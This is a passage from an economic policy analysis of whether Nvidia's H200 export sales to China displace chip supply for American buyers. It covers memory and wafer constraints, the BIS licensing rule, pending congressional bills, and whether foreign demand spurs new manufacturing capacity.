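It is too lenient in another respect, because it takes the price as given. If Nvidia could not sell to China, it would eventually have to cut the price to sell its stock, and American buyers might take several hundred thousand H200s at $15,000. A sale to China at $27,000 would displace those buyers, even though none of them would have paid that much. Nobody outside Nvidia knows how far the price would have fallen.

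### H200s that nobody has made yet

New production displaces American chips if three conditions hold:

1. The Chinese and American orders need at least one of the same inputs.
2. That input is scarce.
3. The producer would otherwise have used it for American customers.

The Institute for Progress found strong evidence for all three in 2026. The second is the least controversial, because TSMC and the memory makers all said they couldn't meet demand.

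The first condition depends partly on how closely two chips compete for the same supplies. The H200 and B200 use the same eight-layer stacks of HBM3e memory, so Nvidia can move a stack from one to the other without asking its suppliers to change anything. Vera Rubin uses a newer kind of memory and a different wafer process. The factories for the two generations share much of their equipment, but the suppliers would have to change what they make, and they plan production well ahead. A short run of H200s should therefore leave American buyers mainly with fewer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, while years of H200 production could also leave them with fewer Rubins.

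The evidence for the third condition is that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and that American customers were waiting for more. In March 2026 Jensen Huang forecast at least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin sales through 2027 and added that "we are going to be short".

Which buyers get fewer chips depends on where Nvidia gets the manufacturing capacity for its sales abroad. If it uses capacity it has already booked, its other customers wait longer, and xAI is especially exposed because it buys almost only Nvidia chips. If Nvidia books extra capacity, Google, Amazon or Apple could get fewer of their own chips made. An H200 made in place of an iPhone processor does not reduce the United States' AI computing power.

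### What 100,000 H200s cost in B200s

The report's best-known figure, which follows from the specifications of two chips, is that each H200 made for China deprives American customers of 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains.

| | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stacks | 6 | 8 |
| Large processor dies | 1 | 2 |
| Dense 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 4,500 trillion |

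If memory is the scarce input, the calculation is:

B200s lost = 100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000

computing power lost ÷ gained = (75,000 × 4,500) ÷ (100,000 × 1,979) = 1.7

The third row of the specifications is easy to get wrong, because manufacturers often advertise a speed that assumes the chip can skip zeros, which is twice the dense speed. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) lists this doubled figure for the H200, 3,958 trillion operations per second. Comparing it with the B200's dense speed would give a ratio of 0.85 instead of the correct 1.7, and would make the trade look favorable to the United States. Epoch AI's data imply a slightly faster B200, worth about 2.5 H100e instead of 2.3, which would raise the ratio to 1.9.

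The calculation also assumes that processors are plentiful. Making 75,000 B200s takes 150,000 dies, but cancelling 100,000 H200s frees only 100,000. The other 50,000 have to come from somewhere, and TSMC's wafers were scarce too. If wafers are the limit, the same 100,000 dies make 50,000 B200s:

computing power lost ÷ gained = (50,000 × 4,500) ÷ (100,000 × 1,979) = 1.1

This assumes the dies are the same size and equally likely to work, which is roughly right because both are close to the largest size the machines can print. The answer is still 1.1 if memory and wafers are both short, because the dies run out first. The 50,000 B200s would use 400,000 of the 600,000 memory stacks and leave the rest for other chips.

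Both ratios count losses to all other buyers. The American loss is a quarter smaller if 75% of the displaced B200s would have gone to the United States, in line with its share of the world's computing power.

| What is scarce | B200s lost per 100,000 H200s | Lost by all other buyers, per unit China gains | Lost in the United States, per unit China gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 75,000 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
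| Wafers, with or without memory | 50,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The claim that America loses more than China gains therefore holds when only memory is scarce, but probably not when wafers are scarce too. The Institute for Progress calls its figures maximums because they assume that memory makers can't produce any extra stacks. If memory makers could supply half the stacks for the H200s by making less laptop memory, the figure of 1.7 would fall to about 0.85.

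Packaging could be the limit instead, but that case is hard to quantify. The American firm Amkor reportedly packages most of the H200s for China, which leaves TSMC with fewer to package, but nobody has published how much capacity Amkor has. H200s and B200s also use different versions of CoWoS packaging, so spare H200 packaging lines may not be able to package B200s.

The report gives higher ratios for other chips, up to 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200. These ratios count memory stacks without adjusting for the number of layers in each. The Maia 200's stacks have twelve layers and the H200's have eight, so six H200 stacks contain only enough layers for four Maia stacks. If the shortage is of memory layers rather than the machines that stack them, the Maia 200's ratio falls from 2.6 to 1.7.

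The sale would also only delay other buyers' chips. They would be short of 75,000 B200s until the queue cleared, while China would keep its 100,000 H200s for their whole working life. If that life is four years, China gains the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for four years, and the other buyers lack the equivalent of about 170,000 until the queue clears. They lose more computing than China gains only if the queue lasts longer than about two years and four months.

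### What happened when sales to China stopped

The April 2025 block on the H20 shows the difference between chips already in stock and the capacity to make more. Nvidia had finished chips and ordered parts for more, and it took a $4.5 billion charge because it no longer expected to sell them. The charge was smaller than the $5.5 billion it had originally warned of because it could reuse some of the materials. A customer outside China later bought about $650 million worth of H20s, so even a chip designed for the Chinese market had some value elsewhere.

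The production capacity was much easier to reuse than the unsold H20s, which were nearly useless to American cloud companies. The Information reported that Nvidia had cancelled the capacity it had booked at TSMC, which then used the lines to make other chips for other customers. When the Commerce Department relented in July, Huang said that making new H20s could take nine months.

Nvidia's accounts show how the company fared without those sales.

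| Quarter ending | Nvidia's total revenue | H20 sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | None |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | About $50 million |

Total sales rose as sales to China vanished, which is consistent with the displacement argument. But Nvidia was increasing Blackwell production anyway, so we can't tell from the table what it would have sold if China had stayed open. Nvidia estimated that it lost about $8 billion in sales in the July quarter. That figure is plausible because other buyers can replace Chinese ones only as fast as factories can switch products, and half-finished H20s can't become Blackwells within three months.

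The Institute for Progress's most direct evidence is that Nvidia moved capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin in March 2026. This is good evidence that the capacity had another use, but weaker evidence that making the 250,000 existing H200s had deprived American buyers of as many Rubins, because Rubins don't use the H200's memory or wafers. American buyers are more likely to have lost Blackwells, since the 250,000 H200s needed 1.5 million memory stacks, enough for 187,500 Blackwell B200s.

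Within weeks, Huang said that Nvidia was restarting H200 production because Beijing had given approvals. Nvidia was therefore willing to take capacity back for Chinese customers while American customers were still waiting.

### Nvidia's denial

When Congress took up the question in 2025, Nvidia said its worldwide sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. That December, the company said licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply U.S. customers.

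For H200s in stock, Nvidia may well be right that a sale abroad doesn't leave another buyer without a chip. The company had earlier alarmed people by describing its chips as sold out. It then explained that cloud firms had rented out all the Hoppers they owned, while Nvidia still had plenty to sell. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* also mentions this correction. The large unsold stock later that year supports Nvidia's explanation.

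Nvidia's denial is hard to believe for new chips. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who doubts Huang's account of the queue, argues that as long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, chips for China come out of everyone else's supply. TechInsights likewise expected extra Chinese demand to compete directly with demand from existing customers. Nvidia's statement could still be true in a narrow sense. The company might deliver every American order on the promised date, but if it had not been making H200s, it might have promised earlier dates or accepted larger orders.

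Nvidia's commercial interests don't protect American buyers either. An H200 at $27,000 brings in $4,500 for each of its six memory stacks. A B200 would have to sell for $36,000 to bring in as much per stack, or $54,000 to bring in as much per die. If Nvidia is short of parts, it could therefore earn at least as much, before the 25% tariff and other costs, by making the older chip for China. TechInsights thought that competition for scarce supply might even let Nvidia raise its prices enough to cover the tariff, in which case customers who did get chips would pay more for them.

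Nvidia has lobbied hard to sell chips to China, and it has reasons to do so even if new chips for China mostly replace chips for Americans. 700,000 unsold H200s were worth about $19 billion at the Chinese price. Nvidia also has reason to keep Chinese developers from getting used to Huawei's chips, and to want more bidders in case American demand weakens.

### What the January 2026 rule asks exporters to prove

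The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider licences for chips up to about the level of the H200, on conditions meant to prevent displacement. An exporter must certify, with supporting data, that:

- the sale will not delay any existing or new order for advanced chips from customers in the United States, allowing for normal lead times;
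- the chips will not use foundry capacity, meaning contract chip-making capacity such as TSMC's, that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States;
- China and Macau together will receive at most half as many units of the product as customers have received for use in the United States.

The Institute for Progress estimated how many H200s this 50% cap allows. Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. If 75% of them went to the United States, the limit is 2.1 million × 75% × 50%, or 787,500. CNAS (2026) estimated the limit at almost 900,000 H200-equivalents.

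The cap limits how many chips can be sold to China, but it doesn't depend on whether chips are in short supply. An H200 delivered to a Texas data centre in 2024 adds half a chip to the Chinese quota in 2026, whether or not anyone in Texas is now waiting for a chip. If capacity is short, every H200 made for China displaces another chip, from the first to the 700,000th.

The most important condition is the certificate on foundry capacity, which an honest exporter would have struggled to sign for new H200s in 2026. BIS has still approved sales of more than 879,000 chips. Nvidia's old stock of 700,000 H200s could account for most of them, which would be consistent with the rule. The rest, at least 179,000, would have to be new H200s, chips of another type, or chips that companies never end up shipping. The approvals alone don't prove that BIS ignored its own test, but few further licences could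 rely only on old stock.

The wording may also leave a gap for memory. The first condition protects American orders for the exporter's own products. The second also protects other companies' customers, but it refers to foundries, a term not normally used for memory makers such as SK Hynix and Micron. If Nvidia bought extra memory for H200s and left Google without enough, neither condition would clearly apply. The largest estimate of American losses, the 1.7 figure, assumes that memory is the scarce input.

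An exporter may not know the answers. Nvidia knows its own orders but not what TSMC would do with a production slot that Nvidia gave up. The Institute for Progress suggests that BIS ask TSMC and the memory makers directly, and count gaps in the answers against the application. This seems sensible, and BIS has reserved the right to check certificates by any method it chooses.

### The GAIN AI Act

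A simpler way to find out whether American customers want a chip is to offer it to them first. Congress has considered requiring this in the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers a right of first refusal on chips that a company seeks a licence to sell to China. For example, if Alibaba had agreed to buy 10,000 H200s and an American cloud company wanted 4,000 of them, Alibaba could buy only the other 6,000.

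In September 2025 the version of the act in the Senate's defence bill covered overseas buyers in general, and a similar amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) barred exporters from offering better prices or terms to foreigners than to Americans. By the end of October, however, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) covered only exports to countries of concern, such as China.

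Critics object to the act's effect on the market. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that foreign buyers will offer less if another buyer can take the chips at the last minute, and that public notice of pending deals will lower the value of American chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that the act would also cover older chips designed to comply with earlier controls. These effects would cost Nvidia money, but neither objection answers the claim that American buyers are going without chips.

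A more basic weakness of the act is that its right of first refusal works much less well for chips Nvidia hasn't made yet than for chips in stock. Suppose Nvidia plans to make 100,000 new H200s for China and offers them to American companies, which decline because they want Blackwells. The sale passes the test, although it leaves those companies with up to 75,000 fewer B200s. The September amendment also required exporters to certify that a sale would not reduce production capacity for Americans. Read literally, though, that requirement applied only to capacity for the same product, so it would not have counted the missing B200s either.

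Nvidia got the measure removed from the 2025 defence bill with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A separate House bill went to the Foreign Affairs Committee on 31 October 2025 and was still there in April 2026 (LegisLetter's *H.R. 5885*).

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act has advanced further. It would give Congress at least 30 days' notice of each licence for China, cancel the licences BIS has already issued, and block new ones until the administration delivers a national strategy.

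The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) also contains the toughest supply test so far. Officials would have to certify that there were enough major components, including high-bandwidth memory, to meet "the entirety of the demand of United States persons". That would close the possible gap for memory in the January rule, but it is also close to a ban. Memory makers were sold out for 2026, so no official could honestly have signed such a certificate that year. The phrase also doesn't specify a price, and Americans would always want more memory if it were cheap enough.

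The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, is less strict. It would require officials to certify that a licence would not harm the American defence industrial base, which the bill defines to include the availability of chips and memory. An official could more easily argue that a small sale from old stock met that standard.

A version of the act went into the annual defence bill over the summer. That version cut a proposed ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China from two years to 18 months, according to a July newsletter from the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The House's final text of the defence bill includes the act, and on 9 December 2026 The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. BIS doesn't license Blackwells for China now, so the ban would free no capacity for American buyers, but it would prevent the administration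 from starting to license them for at least 18 months.

### Buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia

The calculation is simpler for other foreign buyers. They mostly buy the same chips as American companies, so each chip sold to them usually displaces an identical one, and the 1.7 figure doesn't apply. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales equivalent to as many as 35,000 top Blackwell chips each to G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia. If Nvidia fills both orders while it has a queue, other customers will wait longer for as many as 70,000 Blackwells.

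Yet neither the January rule nor the later version of the GAIN AI Act applies a supply test to such sales. The House's AI OVERWATCH bill would make some of them easier by exempting trusted American companies from licences in friendly countries, provided they keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Military concerns can justify treating China differently, but concern about American supply alone can't, because a Blackwell sold to Abu Dhabi is just as unavailable to an American company as one sold to Shanghai.

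It matters who uses the chips sold abroad. If an American AI company rents them in Abu Dhabi, its engineers can use them much as if they were in Virginia, and some other customer may be the one that goes without. An American buyer that misses out on chips also loses little at first if its own site still lacks electricity.

In Southeast Asia, a data-centre company displaces other buyers when it buys its chips, regardless of who later rents them. A Malaysian operator that buys 15,000 B200s leaves 15,000 fewer for the other customers in Nvidia's queue, whether it rents them to ByteDance or to a Malaysian bank. If the November 2026 rule makes operators cancel orders meant for Chinese tenants, the next customers in the queue should get those chips. As long as the queue lasts, Nvidia would then recover much of the revenue that Jefferies expects it to lose because of the rule.

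### The smuggled chip

Smuggling displaces other buyers just as a lawful sale does, because a smuggled chip starts as an ordinary order. When Company-1 ordered servers from Supermicro, Nvidia's chips went into them instead of into servers for another customer. That customer's loss was the same whether the servers stayed in Southeast Asia or went on to China. Seizing the servers at an airport comes too late to help that customer, unless the authorities resell them, but refusing the original order lets the next customer have the chips.

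New H200s for China can cost other buyers more than smuggling does. Suppose Chinese firms gain 100,000 H100e.

| How China gets 100,000 H100e | What other buyers lose |
|---|---|
| About 44,000 smuggled B200s | 100,000 H100e |
| 100,000 newly made, licensed H200s | About 110,000 to 170,000 H100e |
| 100,000 licensed H200s from unwanted stock | Little or nothing |

The first two rows assume that Nvidia has a queue of buyers, and the second also assumes that memory or wafers are scarce. The smuggled B200s take less from other buyers because each one makes better use of scarce parts than an H200 does. This doesn't justify tolerating smuggling, because buyers who get chips that way avoid every check on who they are. But if licensing is meant to undercut smugglers without hurting American customers, the licences should cover old stock and not new production.

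## Does foreign demand lead to more chips being made later?

Manufacturers can build new factories in two to four years, so over that period a chip sold to China need not reduce the supply for other buyers. Foreign demand adds to the world's stock of chips if it leads manufacturers to build capacity they would not otherwise have built.

### If the price clears the market

In the standard economic model, sellers charge the market-clearing price. Supply elasticity, *s*, is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. The size of demand elasticity, *d*, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%.

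Suppose the market sells Q chips, and a new foreign buyer wants one more at the old price.

1. Buyers now want one chip too many, so the price rises by some small fraction, p.
2. Manufacturers respond by making s × p × Q more chips.
3. Other buyers respond by taking d × p × Q fewer.
4. Together, the extra chips and the chips other buyers give up must supply the new buyer, so (s + d) × p × Q = 1.
5. Therefore p × Q = 1 ÷ (s + d).

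Putting that into steps 2 and 3 gives:

additional chips = s ÷ (s + d)

chips other buyers give up = d ÷ (s + d)

For example, take a market of a million chips at $30,000 each, a foreign order for 10,000 more, and d = 1.

| Supply elasticity | Price rise | Additional chips | Chips others give up | Additional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $270 | 900 | 9,100 | 9% |
| 1 | $150 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
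| 5 | $50 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 83% |

These elasticities are illustrations. There seems to be no reliable published estimate for AI chips, and Nvidia's accounts show why one would be hard to make. Nvidia reports that its data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October 2026, while its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose only from 73.4% to 74.8%. Manufacturers had planned much of that output long before, on the basis of forecasts, so these figures are weak evidence that supply is elastic enough for output to double with hardly any rise in price. Customers who reportedly offered TSMC twice the normal price for wafers still had to wait, which suggests an elasticity near zero over a few months.

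If buyers need chips so badly that they barely cut their purchases when the price rises, d is small, and the formula implies that most of the new order comes from extra output. With s = 1 and d = 0.25, the additional share is 80%. This doesn't protect such a buyer in Nvidia's queue, who can't keep a place by paying more.

### Why AI chips don't fit the formula

Nvidia rations its chips, so the process can fail at step 1. An order from Alibaba makes the queue longer but doesn't raise the price, so manufacturers have no price incentive to make more. The formula suits ordinary computer memory better because memory prices move much more freely.

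The formula also assumes many competing manufacturers, each too small to affect the price. But AI chips depend on TSMC, three memory makers and ASML. Suppose a memory maker sells 100 stacks at a profit of $100 each, and adding 20 more would lower the price of every stack by $20. Its profit would fall from $10,000 to 120 × $80, or $9,600, even though each new stack would earn $80. It therefore has a reason not to make the extra stacks, even if customers want them, unless it expects a rival to add them anyway.

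A factory that TSMC starts now will open around 2028 and run for many years, so today's price matters to the decision to build only as a clue to later demand. Whether Chinese demand affects chip supply in the medium run therefore depends on whether it changes manufacturers' forecasts and whether they adjust their building plans in response.

### The case that foreign sales add supply

Jensen Huang claims that no chip-making bottleneck lasts more than two or three years if suppliers expect demand. "You just need a demand signal," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said Nvidia sends this signal partly through contracts and partly by telling suppliers' chief executives how big the industry will become. Suppliers invest, he said, because they know Nvidia can resell what they make. He added that if he can convince TSMC, ASML will be convinced too.

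If Nvidia expected sales to China to increase its total sales, it could commit to buying more wafers, memory and packaging, and its suppliers could expand capacity to meet that commitment.

Nvidia's supply commitments, which cover parts and manufacturing capacity it has agreed to buy, rose almost eightfold in a year while its revenue doubled.

| Reported for the quarter ending | Supply commitments |
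|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The earliest figure comes from Boardroom Alpha's copy of Nvidia's financial commentary. The latest comes from *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing. Shilov gives a larger total, $540 billion, but it also includes commitments to customers.

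The $390 billion in commitments would pay for more than three years of output at the October quarter's production costs of about $29 billion. But Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 75% in the next financial year. If it does, and margins are close to the 71–72% forecast for the current quarter, the commitments would cover a little less than two years. Building a factory takes roughly that long, so suppliers could reasonably treat the commitments as a reason to build one.

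Some of the money goes into new capacity. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes Nvidia's billion-dollar deals in October 2026 with six suppliers of packaging, testing and other components. Nvidia announced more deals in November, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* reprints the press release. Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the small boards beneath packaged chips, plans to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level, with the extra capacity due in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia is also investing billions in packaging lines at SPIL, another Taiwanese company, and this should increase the capacity reserved for Nvidia by mid-2029. Nvidia's agreements with Amkor, worth nearly $3 billion, include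 advance payments.

Those dates are between 22 and 32 months after the announcement, which fits Huang's two or three years.

The memory contracts are harder to interpret. Most of the $279 billion reported in the summer came from long-term memory deals with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원* (Jeong, 2026). Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, notes that investors could read such purchases as confidence in future orders or as protection against a shortage. A contract adds to the world's memory supply if it leads SK Hynix to build a factory, but if it reserves memory SK Hynix would have made anyway, it only keeps that memory from other buyers such as Google.

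The commitments are therefore good evidence that Nvidia's expectations can move investment, but much weaker evidence that Nvidia needs sales to China for that to happen. Total commitments more than tripled between April and October 2026, when Nvidia was selling little to China. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to 75% in November, after it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.

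### The case that they add nothing

Manufacturers already turn orders away, so they would probably learn little from turning away one more. When TSMC's customers wanted three times as many 3-nanometre wafers as it could make, it already had clear evidence of unmet demand.

Mowshowitz notes that Huang claims he can expand his whole supply chain with a few years' notice but "keeps not scaling it up sufficiently". A persistent shortage doesn't refute Huang's claim about individual bottlenecks, because suppliers can double packaging capacity in two years and still not have enough if demand has tripled. But it counts against the hope that more demand will soon bring enough supply for everyone. If forecasts keep underestimating demand, there will be no spare supply to fill each new Chinese order.

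China's orders are also small compared with the demand that manufacturers already know about. The 2 million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered for 2026 would have cost about $54 billion, or an eighth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its October rate. Wallstreetcn reports that the American AI company Anthropic alone has signed contracts worth more than $180 billion for computing power, with deliveries into 2028. Those contracts are with cloud companies, and only part of the money will go to chip makers, but TSMC can learn more about demand in 2028 from them than from orders for a chip that first shipped in 2024.

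The effect of Chinese demand on future chip production depends on why manufacturers aren't building faster. If TSMC is already installing machines as fast as toolmakers can deliver them, Chinese demand can't speed it up. But if TSMC is holding back because demand might collapse before a new factory opens, a reliable extra customer could persuade it to build more.

### The fear of a glut

A manufacturer deciding today how much capacity to have in 2028 has to consider a slump as well as a boom. Suppose it thinks three levels of demand are equally likely. If the market is open, Chinese buyers will want 30 chips in all three cases.

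| Demand in 2028 | Outside China | Including China |
|---|---|---|
| Slump | 80 | 110 |
| Middle | 120 | 150 |
| Boom | 160 | 190 |

The capacity to make one chip costs $55. It earns $100 if the manufacturer uses it and nothing if it stands idle, so it is worth building if the chance of using it is more than 55%.

Without China, the manufacturer builds capacity for 120 chips, because it has a two in three chance of needing the 120th but only a one in three chance of needing the 121st. With China, it builds capacity for 150 by the same reasoning, so Chinese demand adds capacity for 30 chips.

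Now suppose the boom comes. Buyers want 190 chips, the manufacturer can make 150, and 40 orders go unfilled. If China had never been a customer, buyers would have wanted 160 chips, the manufacturer could have made 120, and 40 orders would still have gone unfilled. Buyers outside China can get 120 chips in both cases, because the manufacturer would not have built the extra capacity without China. Someone who looked only at the queue would wrongly conclude that each Chinese order had taken a chip from another buyer.

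A queue of orders in 2026 is weak evidence that customers will still be there in 2029, and a wider pool of customers makes it less likely that a factory will stand idle. This is the best reply to the claim that one more order adds no new information about demand.

The result depends on Chinese demand lasting when demand elsewhere is weak. If Chinese firms wanted the 30 chips only in a boom, total demand in the three cases would be 80, 120 and 190. The manufacturer would go back to building for 120, and in a boom Chinese buyers would compete with everyone else for those 120 chips.

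Chinese demand for chips may be partly independent of American demand. American cloud companies depend on American investors and lenders, but ByteDance could keep spending its own money if those investors lost confidence. A disappointing year for AI products, though, could reduce demand in both countries at once. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so their demand for Nvidia's may shrink as Huawei's output grows, just when the new factories open.

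Huang's remarks suggest that the industry prefers shortages to gluts. He told Patel that it is good for demand at any moment to exceed total supply, and that the opposite is "obviously less good". That is true for Nvidia, which sells everything it makes in a shortage. It also means that the queue for chips is partly a choice, which gives some support to the reply about gluts.

### How the builders decide

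TSMC's behaviour fits both explanations for slow building. At the start of 2026, it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year on factories and equipment, up from about $41 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in January that he was nervous about investing so much and that doing it carelessly would be a disaster for the company. He had questioned the cloud companies that buy from TSMC's customers to find out whether their demand was real and whether they could pay.

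A company worried only about how fast it could get machines would have had less need to ask. But by October 2026, TSMC had acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply. If that lasts, physical limits will matter more than companies' willingness to risk investing for factories opening in the next year or two.

TSMC has not treated China as essential to its plans. When an analyst asked in October 2025 about the loss of Chinese business, Wei replied that he expected AI demand to grow strongly even with limited opportunities there. Because this forecast is already high without China, Chinese demand would add less to it. But Wei was answering a question about growth and did not say what TSMC would build if the Chinese market were open.

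Memory makers have a more recent reason to fear a glut. In 2023, after demand for phones and computers fell, SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion), and both it and Micron cut investment sharply. They are building again, and in December 2025 Micron planned to spend about $20 billion in its 2026 financial year, up from about $14 billion the year before.

If Nvidia has signed a long-term contract to buy SK Hynix's memory until 2028, Nvidia bears most of the risk of a slump, depending on the cancellation terms. That strengthens the case that Chinese demand affects later production, because access to China matters far more to Nvidia than to a memory maker. American rules also restrict sales of HBM to China, so most Chinese demand for foreign HBM can lawfully reach SK Hynix or Micron only through orders for finished chips.

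ASML is further from the final customer because it builds machines for TSMC and the memory makers, so it mostly follows their expansion plans. In January 2026 it forecast sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for the year and expected about a fifth to come from China. Factories in China buy its older machines, because ASML has never had permission to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines there. The older machines help Chinese companies make their own chips, and sales of them don't show how many Nvidia chips China would buy.

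### Why a reversible policy weakens the signal

The manufacturer has to guess whether China will be open in 2028, though the example has so far assumed that it knows. Its guess affects whether the capacity for the last 30 chips is worth building. The rest of the example assumes that access to China doesn't depend on demand elsewhere.

| Chance that China is open | Chance of using the extra capacity | Worth building? |
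|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | No |
| 50% | 50% | No |
| 70% | 57% | Yes |
| 100% | 67% | Yes |

The manufacturer builds only if it thinks there is at least a 65% chance that China will be open. A one in two chance produces no extra capacity at all, rather than half of it. (With many manufacturers and more varied forecasts, the change would be smoother.)

The US and Chinese governments both have to agree to the trade. If each has an 80% chance of allowing it, and they decide independently, the chance that both allow it is 64%, which is slightly too low.

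If the manufacturer has built capacity for 120 chips and sales to China are then unexpectedly allowed during a boom, Chinese buyers can take up to 30 chips that others would have had. If everyone had known years earlier that these sales would be allowed, there would have been 150 chips. On-off licensing is therefore the worst outcome for other buyers, because chips are sold to China during a shortage but no factories were built to supply those sales.

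The actual policy on the H20 and H200 has been about as unpredictable as this, and Nvidia has already lost money on parts it ordered for H20s. After this experience, Nvidia would be unwise to order a factory's worth of parts for 2028 just because it had a licence.

The January 2026 rule's limit on chip performance further weakens the incentive to add capacity for China. Few manufacturers will design factories to make H200s in 2028, when the chip will be four years old. Chinese demand could justify new capacity only if manufacturers expected the limit to rise over time, but Congress is now close to banning Blackwell sales to China for 18 months.

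Nvidia can partly protect itself against losing an export licence. Parts that also fit its American products are easier to redirect, at least while other customers are waiting. It could also ask Chinese customers to pay in advance. Neither helps much in the kind of slump the builders were worried about, when there are no other buyers for the parts.

### Does China's money pay for better chips?

Another argument for foreign sales is that revenue from China helps pay for research on Nvidia's next designs, and better designs get more computing from each wafer. On this view, a ban could eventually reduce the world's computing power even if factories made the same number of chips.

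Nvidia isn't short of money for research. In the October 2026 quarter, its operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion. It returned three times as much, $28.1 billion, to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. Its board has authorized another $227 billion of buybacks, enough to pay those expenses for six years. If Nvidia had a promising project that needed another billion dollars, it could fund it without sales to China.

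A better version of the argument is that foreign demand gives companies more incentive to design new chips. A chip costs much the same to design whether a company sells one million or two million, so a bigger market makes more projects worth attempting. If China would add an eighth to Nvidia's data-centre sales, some designs that would narrowly lose money today would become worth pursuing. But Nvidia already plans new designs every year for a market that has doubled in twelve months. An extra eighth probably matters at the margin, for specialised products or for a smaller rival such as AMD. It would matter more if growth elsewhere stopped.

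Huang also cares about Chinese programmers, who he says make up half the world's AI developers. If they write software for Nvidia's chips, the chips become more useful to everyone. That may benefit Nvidia and its customers, but it isn't a reason to expect more wafers to be made.

### If the boom fades

If demand falls below capacity, an order from China does not take chips from other buyers willing to pay the going price. The formula also becomes more useful, because companies with idle factories can raise output cheaply. This is the high-elasticity case in the first example, where at least 83% of a foreign order comes from additional production.

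Chinese orders would affect production only after a delay. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of parts and capacity, and unless it can cancel, suppliers will keep delivering for some time after its customers stop ordering. Sales to China would at first come out of existing stock. Later they would influence whether Nvidia renewed its contracts and whether its suppliers kept their production lines open.

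Keeping those lines open could help American buyers in the next boom. Memory makers cut investment in the 2023 slump and were short of capacity three years later. In the earlier example, factories can make 100 chips a quarter and demand outside China falls to 70. If manufacturers would otherwise close the unused capacity, selling the other 30 chips to Chinese buyers keeps it open. American companies can then buy its output when their demand recovers, unless China still wants all 30.

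A Chinese customer would also be worth most to Nvidia at that point, because Nvidia would be paying for parts it could not otherwise sell. In late 2026, however, Nvidia still has a queue of buyers.
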